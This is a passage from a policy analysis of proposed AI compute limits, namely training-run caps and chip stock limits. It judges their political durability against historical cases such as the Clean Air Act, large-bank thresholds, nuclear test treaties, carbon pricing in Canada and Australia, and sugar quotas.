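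A narrower deal may already be possible. The Ratepayer Protection Act, from the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and grid equipment their data centres need. It was blocked in the Senate, but Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, said he would have signed it. The law would have removed Hawley's main reason for a moratorium.

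## Rules whose costs fell on a few: how they passed and whether they lasted

Most of the data centre moratoria are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell from them whether a limit lasts. American limits on car exhaust, large banks and nuclear tests are better evidence, because each has a history of more than 15 years. They also all put their direct costs on a few organised parties, as a run cap would.

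### Why a law can pass and then weaken

Supporters of a law have to win once, often while the public is paying attention. Afterwards their opponents can come back every year to ask for a delay, an exemption or a smaller budget for the agency that enforces it. These later contests are harder for supporters because, as Marver Bernstein argued in his 1955 "life cycle" theory, agencies give in to the companies they regulate once public anger fades. In the passage that Melnick quotes, a young agency has an "aggressive crusading spirit". As it matures, it follows settled procedures, avoids conflict and values good relations with the companies, which still deal with it after voters have turned to other problems.

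The legal scholar Richard Posner suggested in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that this happens because a legislature creates an agency when it cares about a problem, then has less time to supervise the agency as other problems arise. But he doubted that industries regularly take over agencies. He asked why an industry strong enough to do that couldn't stop Congress from creating the agency, and why the industry's customers don't take it over instead. He also pointed out that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads, developed in the opposite direction. Its founding law of 1887 helped the railroads keep their cartels together, and later amendments were harder on them.

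Bernstein's theory could answer Posner's question about Congress, since an industry can lose while voters are angry and win once they stop watching. But he had little systematic evidence. Six years after publishing the theory, he complained in *The Regulatory Process* that researchers had scarcely studied how agencies make policy. In *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) compared several theories with the budgets Congress gave to regulatory agencies. He concluded that producers dominate an agency when voters stop rewarding politicians on the issue, but that the agency can recover if voters start to care again. His results, which he called tentative, suggest that decline is common but not inevitable.

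In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked which laws escape this decline. He followed American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after they passed. Most of them weakened, often without being repealed, according to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008). Patashnik calls one such process smothering, in which a reform remains law while new policies defeat its purpose.

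Reforms lasted when they gave companies or voters a stake in keeping them. After deregulation, airlines bought planes and planned routes for an open market, and restoring the old system would have made many of those investments worthless. Congress also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, so airlines that wanted protection no longer had a regulator to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 gave few companies a comparable stake, and Congress soon began adding tax breaks again.

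In Grossmann's interview *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik cited Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell's study of federal programmes. Each year during its first decade, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, and a 1 percent chance of ending. Over ten years, that amounts to a 34 to 40 percent chance of substantial change or ending, and about a 10 percent chance of ending. Programmes that survived the decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

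A run cap would probably do worse than the average programme, because many programmes pay people who will defend them. Patashnik warns that policies with diffuse benefits and large losses for particular groups are likely to run into trouble, and a run cap has both. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) recommends asking before a policy passes whether it will create supporters afterwards.

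### Car exhaust and the Clean Air Act

The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 percent. Few companies had to make these cuts. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) named five that had applied for more time: American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester. Drivers would also pay through higher car prices, but only after the law had passed.

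The rivalry between President Nixon and Senator Muskie made the law stricter as well as easier to pass. Nixon proposed binding national air quality standards. Muskie, under attack from public interest groups and afraid of being upstaged, responded with the 90 percent cut and a 1975 deadline. Senator Cooper, in an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record, said the committee wanted a deadline because cars were so numerous and mattered so much to air quality. Carmakers did not yet have the technology to meet it, as Time noted three years later.

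The Senate passed the 1970 Clean Air Act unanimously and the House with one vote against, according to National Geographic. Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) recounts that Nixon considered a veto over the car rules until aides persuaded him to sign the bill and seek amendments later. Signing let him take credit for a popular law and still try to weaken it when fewer people were watching.

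The carmakers got much of the delay they wanted. The table combines the original limits and older emission levels from EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations* with the changes Congress made in 1977.

| Pollutant | Typical new car, early 1950s (grams per mile) | Limit in the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original deadline | After the 1977 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
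| Hydrocarbons | nearly 13 | 0.41 | 1975 | Same limit, by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | Same limit, by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0, by 1981 |

The EPA granted the first delay in April 1973, giving manufacturers another year but setting interim limits. A second delay followed. By March 1975 the companies were asking for a third, along with a five-year freeze on the interim limits, according to a *Science* article that Muskie had printed in the Senate record (*Clean Air Act*, 1975). President Ford was willing to freeze somewhat stricter limits in return for a pledge to improve fuel economy by 40 percent. *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)*, a file of White House papers from the Ford Library, includes a draft bill that would have kept the 1975 and 1976 limits until the 1981 model year.

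Carmakers' warnings about cost were not always reliable. In 1973 General Motors said it could not put catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, in its 1975 models. Two years later they were in 85 percent of its cars, and fuel savings more than covered their cost. Converters had already achieved 83 percent of the final reduction in emissions. Honda said it could meet all the legal limits with a different engine, which weakened the claim that nobody could.

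Still, the companies needed Congress to act, because the strict limits would otherwise take effect. Muskie's *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (1977) notes that a filibuster killed a set of amendments in 1976 after negotiators from both chambers had agreed on them. Congress passed a similar bill the next year, which gave the companies five or six more years than the 1970 law had, and a nitrogen oxide limit two and a half times as high. New cars met the amended limits in 1981.

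Congress then tightened the limits in 1990, in another contest between a Republican president and congressional Democrats, and the EPA tightened them again in 1999, when it first held sport utility vehicles to the same national standards as cars. Average carbon monoxide levels in American air eventually fell by 86 percent and nitrogen dioxide levels by 60 percent, according to *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019). Lower emissions from factories and power plants contributed to those declines too.

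Congress kept supervising the EPA, although Bernstein's theory predicted that supervision would fade. EPA officials appeared before its committees 50 to 100 times a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and one head of the agency recalled getting complaints from Muskie's staff nearly every day. Companies also began to defend some rules because, as Melnick explains, a firm that has paid to comply does not want a new competitor to avoid the same expense. Factories that made catalytic converters were of little use to carmakers except for meeting the emission limits, so they were the kind of investment Patashnik has in mind.

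The law's newer climate rules did not last as well. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which dated from 2010, along with the scientific finding that supported them. *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency left the standards for older pollutants in place. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the car and power plant standards will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

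The greenhouse gas standards had less time to build support than the older limits, and an agency rather than Congress had set them. Climate policy also divides the parties much more than smog did in 1970. This partisan divide may be the better explanation, since Patashnik cites evidence that later Congresses are more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported.

### The threshold for large banks

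After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 identified these banks by size, requiring every bank with at least $50 billion in assets to meet extra standards. *Debate continues on raising $50B threshold for enhanced standards* (Svelnis, 2015) lists the standards, which could include holding more capital to absorb losses, limiting short-term debt and writing a plan for an orderly closure if the bank failed.

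The crisis made this possible because taxpayers had just rescued several of the largest banks, and few politicians wanted to defend them in public. But hardly any Republicans voted for the act, so it lacked the broad support that the Clean Air Act had.

Assets, like FLOP, are a proxy for danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains that a bank's failure is dangerous mainly because the bank is complex or because other firms depend on it. Size correlates with both and is much easier to measure. But some members of Congress complained that the $50 billion threshold covered too many banks that posed no wider danger. By March 2015 the Senate Banking Committee had held two hearings on regional banks, and in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion.

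The 2018 law helped smaller banks more than the largest ones. It freed five American banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from almost all the extra standards. It also let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to another 11 banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. Banks above $250 billion kept their obligations. The service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* adds that a smaller bank would also stay covered if international regulators considered it important to the global financial system.

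PYMNTS's *Banks Continue To Search For Regulatory Relief* reported that the bill disappointed the largest banks, which were lobbying to widen it. But it did loosen borrowing limits for large custody banks, which hold securities for other investors, and let large banks count some municipal bonds as easily sold assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018). The Joint Economic Committee's *Dodd Frank Roll Back Bill a Windfall for Big Banks* emphasised the danger from banks that would escape supervision. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that many of the banks taxpayers had rescued would get relief.

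Most of the relief from the extra standards therefore went to 16 regional banks. They were few enough to organise easily, and politicians could defend them without appearing to help Wall Street. The bill also included relief for small community banks, which operate in every state. The law firm Davis Polk counted ten Republican sponsors, nine Democrats and one independent. The largest banks would have found it much harder to assemble that coalition.

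Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, enough to have put it under the automatic standards before 2018. Experts disagree about whether those standards would have saved it. But the government took emergency steps to protect depositors and keep the panic from spreading, which makes it hard to argue that banks of that size posed no wider danger.

The companies just above a run cap may likewise be the best placed to weaken it. Campaigners for raising a cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP could present the change as relief for the ten or so developers on Epoch's list that had not passed 10²⁶, including national champions such as Mistral. The leading developers would benefit too, and could keep quiet.

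### Limits on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent in form for a run cap. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, but did not limit the number of smaller tests. In the United States, the burden fell most directly on the government laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, chiefly Los Alamos and Livermore.

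By the mid-1950s, public opposition to nuclear testing was a significant political force, as the National Academies recount. Much of it came from fear of radioactive fallout. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The agreement addressed the public's most immediate complaint but let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground.

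President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the 150-kiloton treaty in Moscow in July 1974, though no new disaster had forced them to act. The limit was about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but far below the 15,000 kilotons of the largest American test and the 50,000 of the largest Soviet one. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s. The treaty postponed the limit until the end of March 1976, which gave the laboratories time to test larger designs first.

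The laboratories' best-known fights were against stricter bans. Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, testified against the 1963 treaty. In 1978, when President Carter was negotiating a ban on all tests, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that they needed testing to keep existing weapons reliable. Carter never completed the agreement. How much the directors' advice mattered is unclear, because the laboratories had allies in the military and the Senate, and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. But politicians depended on the laboratories for much of the technical evidence, an advantage that AI developers would share.

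They had less to lose from a 150-kiloton limit, since they could keep testing smaller weapons and use the results to design larger ones. The American W88 warhead, which went into production in the late 1980s, has an estimated yield of more than 400 kilotons, although nobody could have tested it at full yield under the limit. Under a run cap, developers could similarly experiment with many small models and use what they learned in a large run if the cap ever ended.

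The Senate took 16 years to approve the treaty. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, according to FAS. Opponents then argued that the Soviet Union was breaking it, and Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) used the alleged violations to argue against ratification. The allegations were hard to judge because the United States had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant earthquake sensors.

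In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. Another page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that this cooperation led to ratification. New rules agreed in June 1990 provided for data exchanges and closer measurement of large tests. The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it took effect in December. By then the Cold War was ending and the laboratories had worked within the limit for 14 years, so ratification required little more of them.

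Lowering the limit to zero by treaty was harder. Governments completed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, and President Clinton reassured the laboratories with a large programme to study ageing weapons through computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records that President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but did not pursue it. The United States stopped testing in 1992 without accepting a permanent legal ban.

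### How far the cases agree

Only the bank rules followed a sudden shock. The Clean Air Act came from years of growing concern and a contest between two politicians, and the 150-kiloton treaty came from diplomacy. In each case, it helped that political leaders expected to gain from acting. A disaster can create that expectation, but it can also arise without one.

The cases are more alike in what happened later. Carmakers got years of delay, regional banks got a higher threshold, and opponents of the test treaty held up ratification, but none of them ended the rule they opposed. A rule's legal status can also differ from how it works in practice. Both governments followed the test treaty for years before it was legally in force, while the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in American regulations for 18 months without anyone enforcing it.

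Some rules are repealed outright, as the vehicle climate standards were. But governments made the limits on CFCs stricter, even though the costs of those limits were also concentrated. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and carmakers eventually had equipment that made the exhaust limits cheap to meet. The regional banks had no such reason to defend the $50 billion threshold, because raising it saved them money.

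Governments adopted all three of these well-known rules, so the examples make adoption look easier than it is. Patashnik similarly argues that people believe government programmes live forever because they remember Social Security and forget the programmes that died. If Congress considered 100 proposals like these and passed five, a history of those five could show what happened to them afterwards but nothing about the other 95. Readers could also mistake a scandal or accident that preceded a law for its cause, because many scandals and accidents produce no law and nobody studies those as examples of how laws pass.

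The problem is smaller for durability, because only rules that pass can last. But rules that overcome strong opposition may start with unusually determined supporters, so a run cap that passed Congress narrowly during a few weeks of alarm might be less durable than the Clean Air Act.

### A cap that has to keep falling

Technological change may threaten a run cap more than repeal does. *How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post about a study of policy persistence, estimates that a policy has a half-life of about 50 years and suggests that technology may make policies obsolete before anyone repeals them. A fixed run cap would become obsolete quickly if the FLOP needed for a given level of ability kept falling each year to about a third of the previous year's level. After five years, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that had needed about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the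 cap began.

A delay would therefore weaken a run cap more than it weakened the exhaust limits. Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit five years late, but advances in engineering did not make a car that emits 0.41 grams per mile any dirtier. At the same rate of progress, raising a run cap fivefold, as Congress did with the bank threshold, would weaken it about as much as leaving it unchanged for a year and a half. Developers could get that result just by stopping Congress or the agency from lowering the cap.

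Investment in compliance, which usually helps build support for a law after it passes, could also undermine a run cap. Carmakers complied by investing in equipment that made cars cleaner, but developers would comply partly by investing in training methods that get more ability from each FLOP, which would make the cap less effective. Developers would also still own or rent enough chips to exceed the cap, so they could benefit from repeal almost immediately.

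Legislators could change this by writing a schedule into the law that automatically lowers the cap each year. Developers would then need a new law to stop the cuts, as the carmakers did in the 1970s. The carmakers got one, but the schedule gave Muskie something to bargain with, and most of the original limits survived.

A fixed schedule could be wrong. Training methods might improve more slowly if developers could no longer experiment with very large runs, or faster if they assigned more researchers to improving them. Carlson and Burtraw recommend giving an agency room to respond to new information, with deadlines and lawsuits to keep it from doing nothing. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. In June 2026 a federal court upheld a stricter soot standard that the Biden administration had set and the Trump administration wanted to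 revoke (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). A run cap would need a review at least once a year, and each review would give developers another chance to argue for a higher cap.

Tightening the cap would also increase the number of opponents. To stay equally strict for five years, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²². If H100s cost $2 an hour and ran at half their peak speed, the smallest banned run would cost about $46,000, compared with $11 million at the start. Universities, start-ups and ordinary software companies could afford to exceed that cap. A cap that at first restricted about twelve developers would then restrict thousands of organisations.

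## Rules whose costs fell on many: how they passed and whether they lasted

A chip stock limit, unlike a run cap, would impose costs on millions of people from the start. Few of them would pay for a lobby, but they can vote, and a cost of a few dollars a week can become the main issue in an election. Whether it does depends largely on whether voters notice the cost and know whom to blame.

### Traceability

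In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold used the term "traceability" for how easily voters can link a cost they feel to a politician's decision. Before voters can punish anyone for a cost, they have to notice it, believe that a government decision caused it, and know which politician or party made that decision. Shoppers are far more likely to notice a new tax than a rise of a few cents in the price of bread.

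Arnold thought that legislators also worry about opinions voters don't hold yet but might form before the next election. Voters are more likely to form them if the cost is large compared with what they are used to, arrives soon after the law passes or falls heavily on one area. They are also more likely to form them if an instigator, someone like Ralph Nader, explains to the public what has happened. A diffuse cost can therefore be harmless to politicians for years and then suddenly become dangerous.

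Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, tested part of this theory on two American job programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired unemployed people and paid them with government cheques. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who hired the workers. A high level of Works Progress spending in a county, compared with a low level, raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.5 percentage points. Public Works spending had no detectable effect, although it also created many jobs. Most of its beneficiaries worked for private firms that supplied materials, and could not have known that the government was paying their wages.

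That is good evidence that using private companies as intermediaries can hide the government's role. But the programmes provided benefits, and people may look harder for someone to blame when they lose money. Hamel also mentions research finding that governors gained votes from tax credits, even though recipients often don't realise the money comes from government.

Legislators may care about traceability more than voters do. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites responded to how traceable a policy was and prospective voters did not. If so, a legislator might reject a chip stock limit for fear of a backlash that would not have happened.

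### Canada's two carbon prices

Canada's carbon pricing is the closest case to a controlled comparison. From 2019, consumers in provinces without an adequate system of their own paid a federal charge on petrol, natural gas and other fuels, while large emitters paid under a separate federal system. The consumer charge ended on 1 April 2025, but the industrial price is still in force.

The consumer charge started at C$20 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reached C$80 in 2024. At that rate it added about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol, or C$8.80 to a 50-litre tank. The government returned most of the money through quarterly rebates. According to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025), the last payment to a family of four ranged from C$220 in Nova Scotia to C$456 in Alberta, with 20 percent more for many rural families.

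Many people did not believe they got their money back. Shiell (2025), in *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?*, cites a January 2024 Abacus poll in which 64 percent of those with an opinion thought the charge was a big reason for higher prices. Only 24 percent believed that most people received at least as much as they paid. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had found that at least 80 percent of households got back at least what they paid, counting only the charge and the rebate.

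The budget officer also estimated that only about 40 percent of households gained overall once the policy's reductions in wages and other income were counted, so some voters who thought they were losing were right. Shiell reworked the figures and concluded that at least half of households gained in 2024–25 in four of the eight affected provinces. The Bank of Canada estimated that the charge added only about 0.15 percentage points a year to inflation, so it can't have been a big reason prices rose.

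Ignorance of the rebates does not fully explain the hostility. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, only 55 percent of people surveyed in Ontario knew they had received one. Later that year, researchers showed some Canadians the exact amount of their rebate. Their support for the charge didn't rise, and they became more likely to think they paid more than they got back. By 2023, the largest group in the affected provinces knew about the rebate but felt it was too small to cover their costs, according to Korzinski (2023).

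Party loyalty mattered a great deal in the politics of Canada's carbon tax. In *How Divisive Politics Doomed Canada's Carbon Tax*, Harrison, Lepissier and colleagues (2026) found that Conservative voters overestimated the tax's effect on petrol prices and underestimated their rebates. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had long campaigned on the slogan "axe the tax". Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, which supported the policy, says in its *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* that fossil fuel companies and their political allies spent over $1 million on Facebook and Instagram advertising that blamed the tax for inflation in 2024.

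The Liberals, who had introduced the charge, began to weaken it in October 2023, when they exempted heating oil for three years. The exemption mostly helped the Atlantic provinces, and other provinces demanded the same for natural gas. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and set the charge to zero in his first act as prime minister, in March 2025. He could do this by regulation, and the government did not propose removing the charge from the law itself until May, as the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) describes.

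### Why the industrial price survived

Large emitters had faced the same schedule of prices per tonne as consumers, but REMI Network's *Carbon price refocused on industrial emitters* (2025) explains that they pay only on emissions above a set limit. For example, a steel plant that emits 100,000 tonnes and has a limit of 90,000 would owe C$800,000 at C$80 a tonne. If it paid for every tonne, as drivers did, it would owe C$8 million.

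The industrial price is harder for voters to see because it reaches them, if at all, through the prices of steel, fertiliser and fuel. It also costs those who pay it much less on average, so they have less to pass on and less reason to fight it. Either difference could explain why it survived.

The industrial carbon price is also much weaker than planned. In May 2026 Carney agreed with Alberta, the main oil-producing province, that the official price there would reach C$100 a tonne in 2027 and C$130 in 2035. The earlier national schedule had aimed for C$170 by 2030. The agreement also loosened companies' emissions limits, which they can meet by buying credits from others that emit less than their limits allow. Those credits were trading at only C$30 to C$35 in early June, according to The Canadian Press' *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada’s emissions* (2026). The Canadian Climate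 Institute warned, the article reports, that the system would mostly deliver compliance on paper.

Ottawa and Alberta now plan to guarantee the price of credits. *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers* (Brezden, 2026) reports concern that taxpayers would bear more of the risk. That would replace one cost that few voters can see with another.

Opponents are working to make the industrial carbon price visible. A taxpayers' group calls it a "hidden industrial carbon tax" and wants Carney to follow the Ontario premier's advice and scrap it (Dahlman (2026), in *Carney needs to scrap industrial carbon tax to make Canada competitive*). In September, Poilievre said it made diesel more expensive to produce (Bronskill (2026), in *Poilievre urges tax cuts to make diesel fuel more affordable*). On 30 November, he linked it to lost jobs at a car plant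 near Toronto (Palliser Post (2026), in *Poilievre demands Ottawa scrap industrial carbon tax over auto job losses*). The industry minister blamed American tariffs instead and did not offer to end the price.

Carney's government has weakened many other climate policies, including some whose costs never appeared on a household bill. In October 2026 it delayed vehicle emissions standards, a decision the Canadian Climate Institute criticised in *Delay of tailpipe standards is a step backwards for affordable electric vehicles* (2026). A general change in priorities may therefore partly explain what happened to both carbon prices. Still, because the cost of one was hard to see, the government had room to bargain over its details, while the cost at the pump left it under pressure to remove the other altogether.

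### Australia and Washington State

Australia's carbon price began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. By law it applied to only a few hundred large emitters, and drivers paid nothing on petrol, but power companies passed the cost on. The government expected the carbon price to raise the average household's total spending by A$9.90 a week, and planned to return slightly more than that through tax cuts and higher benefits.

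Voters could easily name the politician responsible. Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led, then introduced a carbon price that most people called a tax. Mining and other industry groups advertised against it. Electricity bills were already rising quickly, mostly because of spending on power lines, so people could blame the policy for a larger increase than it caused. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to repeal the carbon price, and Parliament abolished it in July 2014.

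The Australian law is a worrying precedent for a chip stock limit. It named large companies, but its opponents persuaded many voters that households were the ones paying. Opponents could make the same argument against a law that named only Nvidia or the hyperscalers.

Voters in Washington State rejected two proposed carbon taxes. The 2016 proposal would have used the money mainly to cut other taxes and lost with 59 percent against. The 2018 proposal would have spent it on clean energy and other projects and lost with 57 percent against. Oil companies provided most of the more than $31 million spent against the 2018 proposal. Industry money alone can't explain both defeats, because the 2016 proposal faced far less industry spending and lost by more, although some environmental groups had also refused to support it.

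The state legislature then passed a limit on emissions in 2021, which requires fuel suppliers and other large emitters to hold permits. When it took effect in 2023, petrol prices rose by 20 to 50 cents a gallon, depending on the estimate. Opponents blamed the law and put its repeal on the ballot in November 2024. About 62 percent of voters chose to keep the law.

By then money from the permits was paying for public transport, ferries and other projects with supporters of their own, and the campaign to keep the law outspent its opponents. When Canada's federal government dropped its consumer carbon charge, Quebec kept its permit system, which raises petrol prices. British Columbia's carbon tax lasted from 2008 to 2025, even though drivers could see it. A cost that voters can trace to a government puts a policy at risk but does not make its repeal certain.

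### Sugar import quotas

The American sugar programme has had its current structure since 1981. The government limits how much sugar can be imported at low tariffs, supports the price through loans to sugar processors, and restricts how much domestic sugar they may sell. Consumers lose an estimated $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year and producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion, according to Food Processing, a trade publication reporting on a federal audit. The audit, GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), puts the net loss to the economy at about $1 billion a year.

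The US sugar programme costs the country's 335 million people an average of about $7 to $10 each a year. They pay much of this through the prices of bread, sweets and soft drinks. The programme also doesn't figure in arguments about the federal budget. The American Sugar Alliance, which represents producers, says the programme is designed to cost taxpayers nothing and has cost them nothing for the past ten years.

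The gains are much more concentrated. GAO's *Sugar Program* (1995) estimated that 1 percent of sugar farms received 42 percent of the growers' benefits in 1991. Farms that gain so much have good reason to pay for a lobby. Ansolabehere (2002) cites a study estimating that a $3,000 contribution from a sugar group made a legislator's vote for sugar subsidies almost certain. That is a suspiciously low price for a vote, and the money may have gone to legislators who already supported the programme.

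Consumers have one well-organised ally, the makers of sweets and other foods. These companies buy sugar in bulk, know exactly what the quotas cost them and have campaigned against the programme for decades, with little success. Auditors recommended in the 1990s that Congress gradually lower the supported price, but the 1996 farm law did not make the changes they wanted. In 2018 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 137 against an attempt to weaken the programme.

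According to a critical opinion article in The Hill, the sugar lobby also tells consumers to blame greedy food processors for high prices. That claim is easier to make when processors set the price on the shelf.

### Fuel-economy standards

Fuel-economy standards raise the price of new cars without appearing as a tax. Congress created them in 1975, after an oil embargo caused petrol shortages, and required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. A company that missed its target paid a fine. Carmakers raised prices to cover the cost of better engines and lighter parts, and buyers got some or all of that money back by using less fuel.

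Most economists think a petrol tax would save as much fuel as fuel-economy standards at a lower cost, because it also gives people a reason to drive less. Congress last raised the federal petrol tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon, and inflation has since more than halved its value. Yet Congress passed a law to tighten the fuel-economy standards in 2007, and later administrations tightened them further. Legislators evidently find it easier to raise the price of cars than the posted price of petrol.

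The standards lasted, but they often went years without being tightened. The requirement for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon in both 1985 and 2010, with a slight dip in the late 1980s. From 1996 to 2001, Congress used annual spending laws to stop officials from working on stricter standards. Manufacturers had an interest in the delay, and the drivers who would have saved fuel had no comparable lobby.

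The government has greatly weakened the fuel-economy standards since 2025. In July of that year, Congress reduced the fine for missing them to zero. In December, the Trump administration proposed a target of about 34.5 miles per gallon for 2031, instead of the roughly 50 required under President Biden. It said the change would reduce the average price of a new car by about $1,000. In arguing for weaker rules, the administration put a number on the hidden cost of the existing ones but said less about the extra fuel that buyers would need.

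### Hidden costs or organised supporters

Rules can survive because few people see their cost or because somebody with a large stake defends them. The cases suggest that these two protections have different effects.

| Rule | How easily voters could see the cost | Organised groups that gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's consumer carbon charge | Very easily | Few | Ended after six years |
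| Australia's carbon price | Easily, once opponents publicised it | Few | Repealed after two years |
| Washington State's permits | Fairly easily | Recipients of the spending | Voters kept it |
| Canada's industrial carbon price | With difficulty | Some sellers of credits | Kept but weakened |
| US fuel-economy standards | With difficulty | Few | Kept, often frozen, then weakened |
| US sugar programme | With difficulty | Sugar growers and processors | Kept largely intact |

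Hiding a rule's cost seems to help it avoid repeal. Organised supporters seem to matter more than hidden costs for keeping the rule strict, because they will notice small changes that voters would miss. The costs of the fuel-economy standards were about as well hidden as those of the sugar quotas, but the standards had no group like the sugar growers behind them, and Congress could set the fine for violations to zero without much public reaction.

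Six cases chosen because they are well known can't firmly establish this pattern. The sugar programme is also smaller than the others, and a policy that cost each American $500 a year would be much harder to hide. Still, the pattern suggests that a chip stock limit could be weakened by exemptions and delays even if nobody noticed its costs. Supporters with a financial stake, such as chip owners earning scarcity rents, might prevent that, but they would also give voters someone to blame if prices became an issue.

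### Whom users would blame for expensive computing

The accounting firm in the earlier example, whose AI bill rose by $8,000, deals only with its software supplier. It is in much the same position as the factory worker whose wages came indirectly from the Public Works Administration.

Users may also attribute a shortage to strong demand, since chip rents rose in early 2026 with no limit in force. That could protect a limit from blame in its first year. But experience in Canada and Australia suggests that voters may instead blame a policy for increases it had little to do with. If a chip law added 10 percent to rents that had already risen by 30 percent, its opponents would have a strong incentive to cite the whole rise.

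More efficient methods could keep prices from rising for some users. If chip rents rose by half while the computing needed for an answer fell by half, each answer would cost 25 percent less to produce. It might have cost much less still without the limit, but most customers would not imagine that lower price. Businesses that need ever more computing, or that track what they pay per hour, would be harder to reassure.

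The design of the limit also affects traceability. Most users would never deal with the officials who enforce a production limit, but a university laboratory ordered to shut down 50 chips under a possession limit would know which government sent the order.

### How opponents could make the cost visible

Companies that want voters to see a cost can print it on the bill. In 2019, Ontario's Conservative government ordered petrol stations to display stickers showing how much the federal carbon charge added to the price. A court struck the order down the next year because it forced businesses to carry a political message. Cloud companies could publicise the cost of a compute limit without a government order. They could add a "federal chip limit surcharge" line to millions of invoices, or tell users on free plans that the law was why an answer was shorter.

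If a compute limit raised rents but not a hyperscaler's own costs, a surcharge would mostly be profit. The hyperscaler might prefer to say little, since customers or journalists might ask where the money went, and the attention could lead to a windfall tax. Chip makers that lost sales and developers that paid the higher rents would have a more persuasive complaint, much as Nvidia did when it fought the AI Diffusion Rule.

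Like the sugar lobby, the government could try to shift the blame, in this case by accusing cloud companies of profiteering. The accusation would have some truth in it and might work for a while, but it would also make the companies less willing to support the limit.

Governments could also auction the right to hold chips and send the proceeds to the public. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1, owners' profits reached $122.6 billion a year. If an auction captured all of that and the United States received 70 percent, it could pay each of its 340 million residents about $250 a year. Canada's experience suggests that people might not be very grateful for the payments. Switzerland's experience is slightly more encouraging. Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance, and in 2019 about 85 percent of residents surveyed did not know they received it.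 Showing them the discount modestly increased support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one.

The limit's benefits would be even harder to trace, because nobody can point to a disaster that didn't happen. Supporters would do better if they could also cite a benefit people notice, such as slower growth in electricity demand from data centres.

### Costs that grow every year

People can get used to a single price increase, but Canada's carbon charge rose every April, with more increases scheduled until 2030. This gave opponents a fixed date for a new campaign each year. Angus Reid Institute's *Centre-left support for carbon tax still strong* found that even among people who would consider voting Liberal under possible new leaders, only 20 to 24 percent wanted the charge to keep rising as planned.

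A fixed chip stock would also produce rising prices, without anyone having to announce them. Suppose that demand at a given price grows by a factor a each year, the permitted stock grows by a factor b, and the price elasticity of demand is e. After t years:

price = starting price × (a/b)^(t/e)

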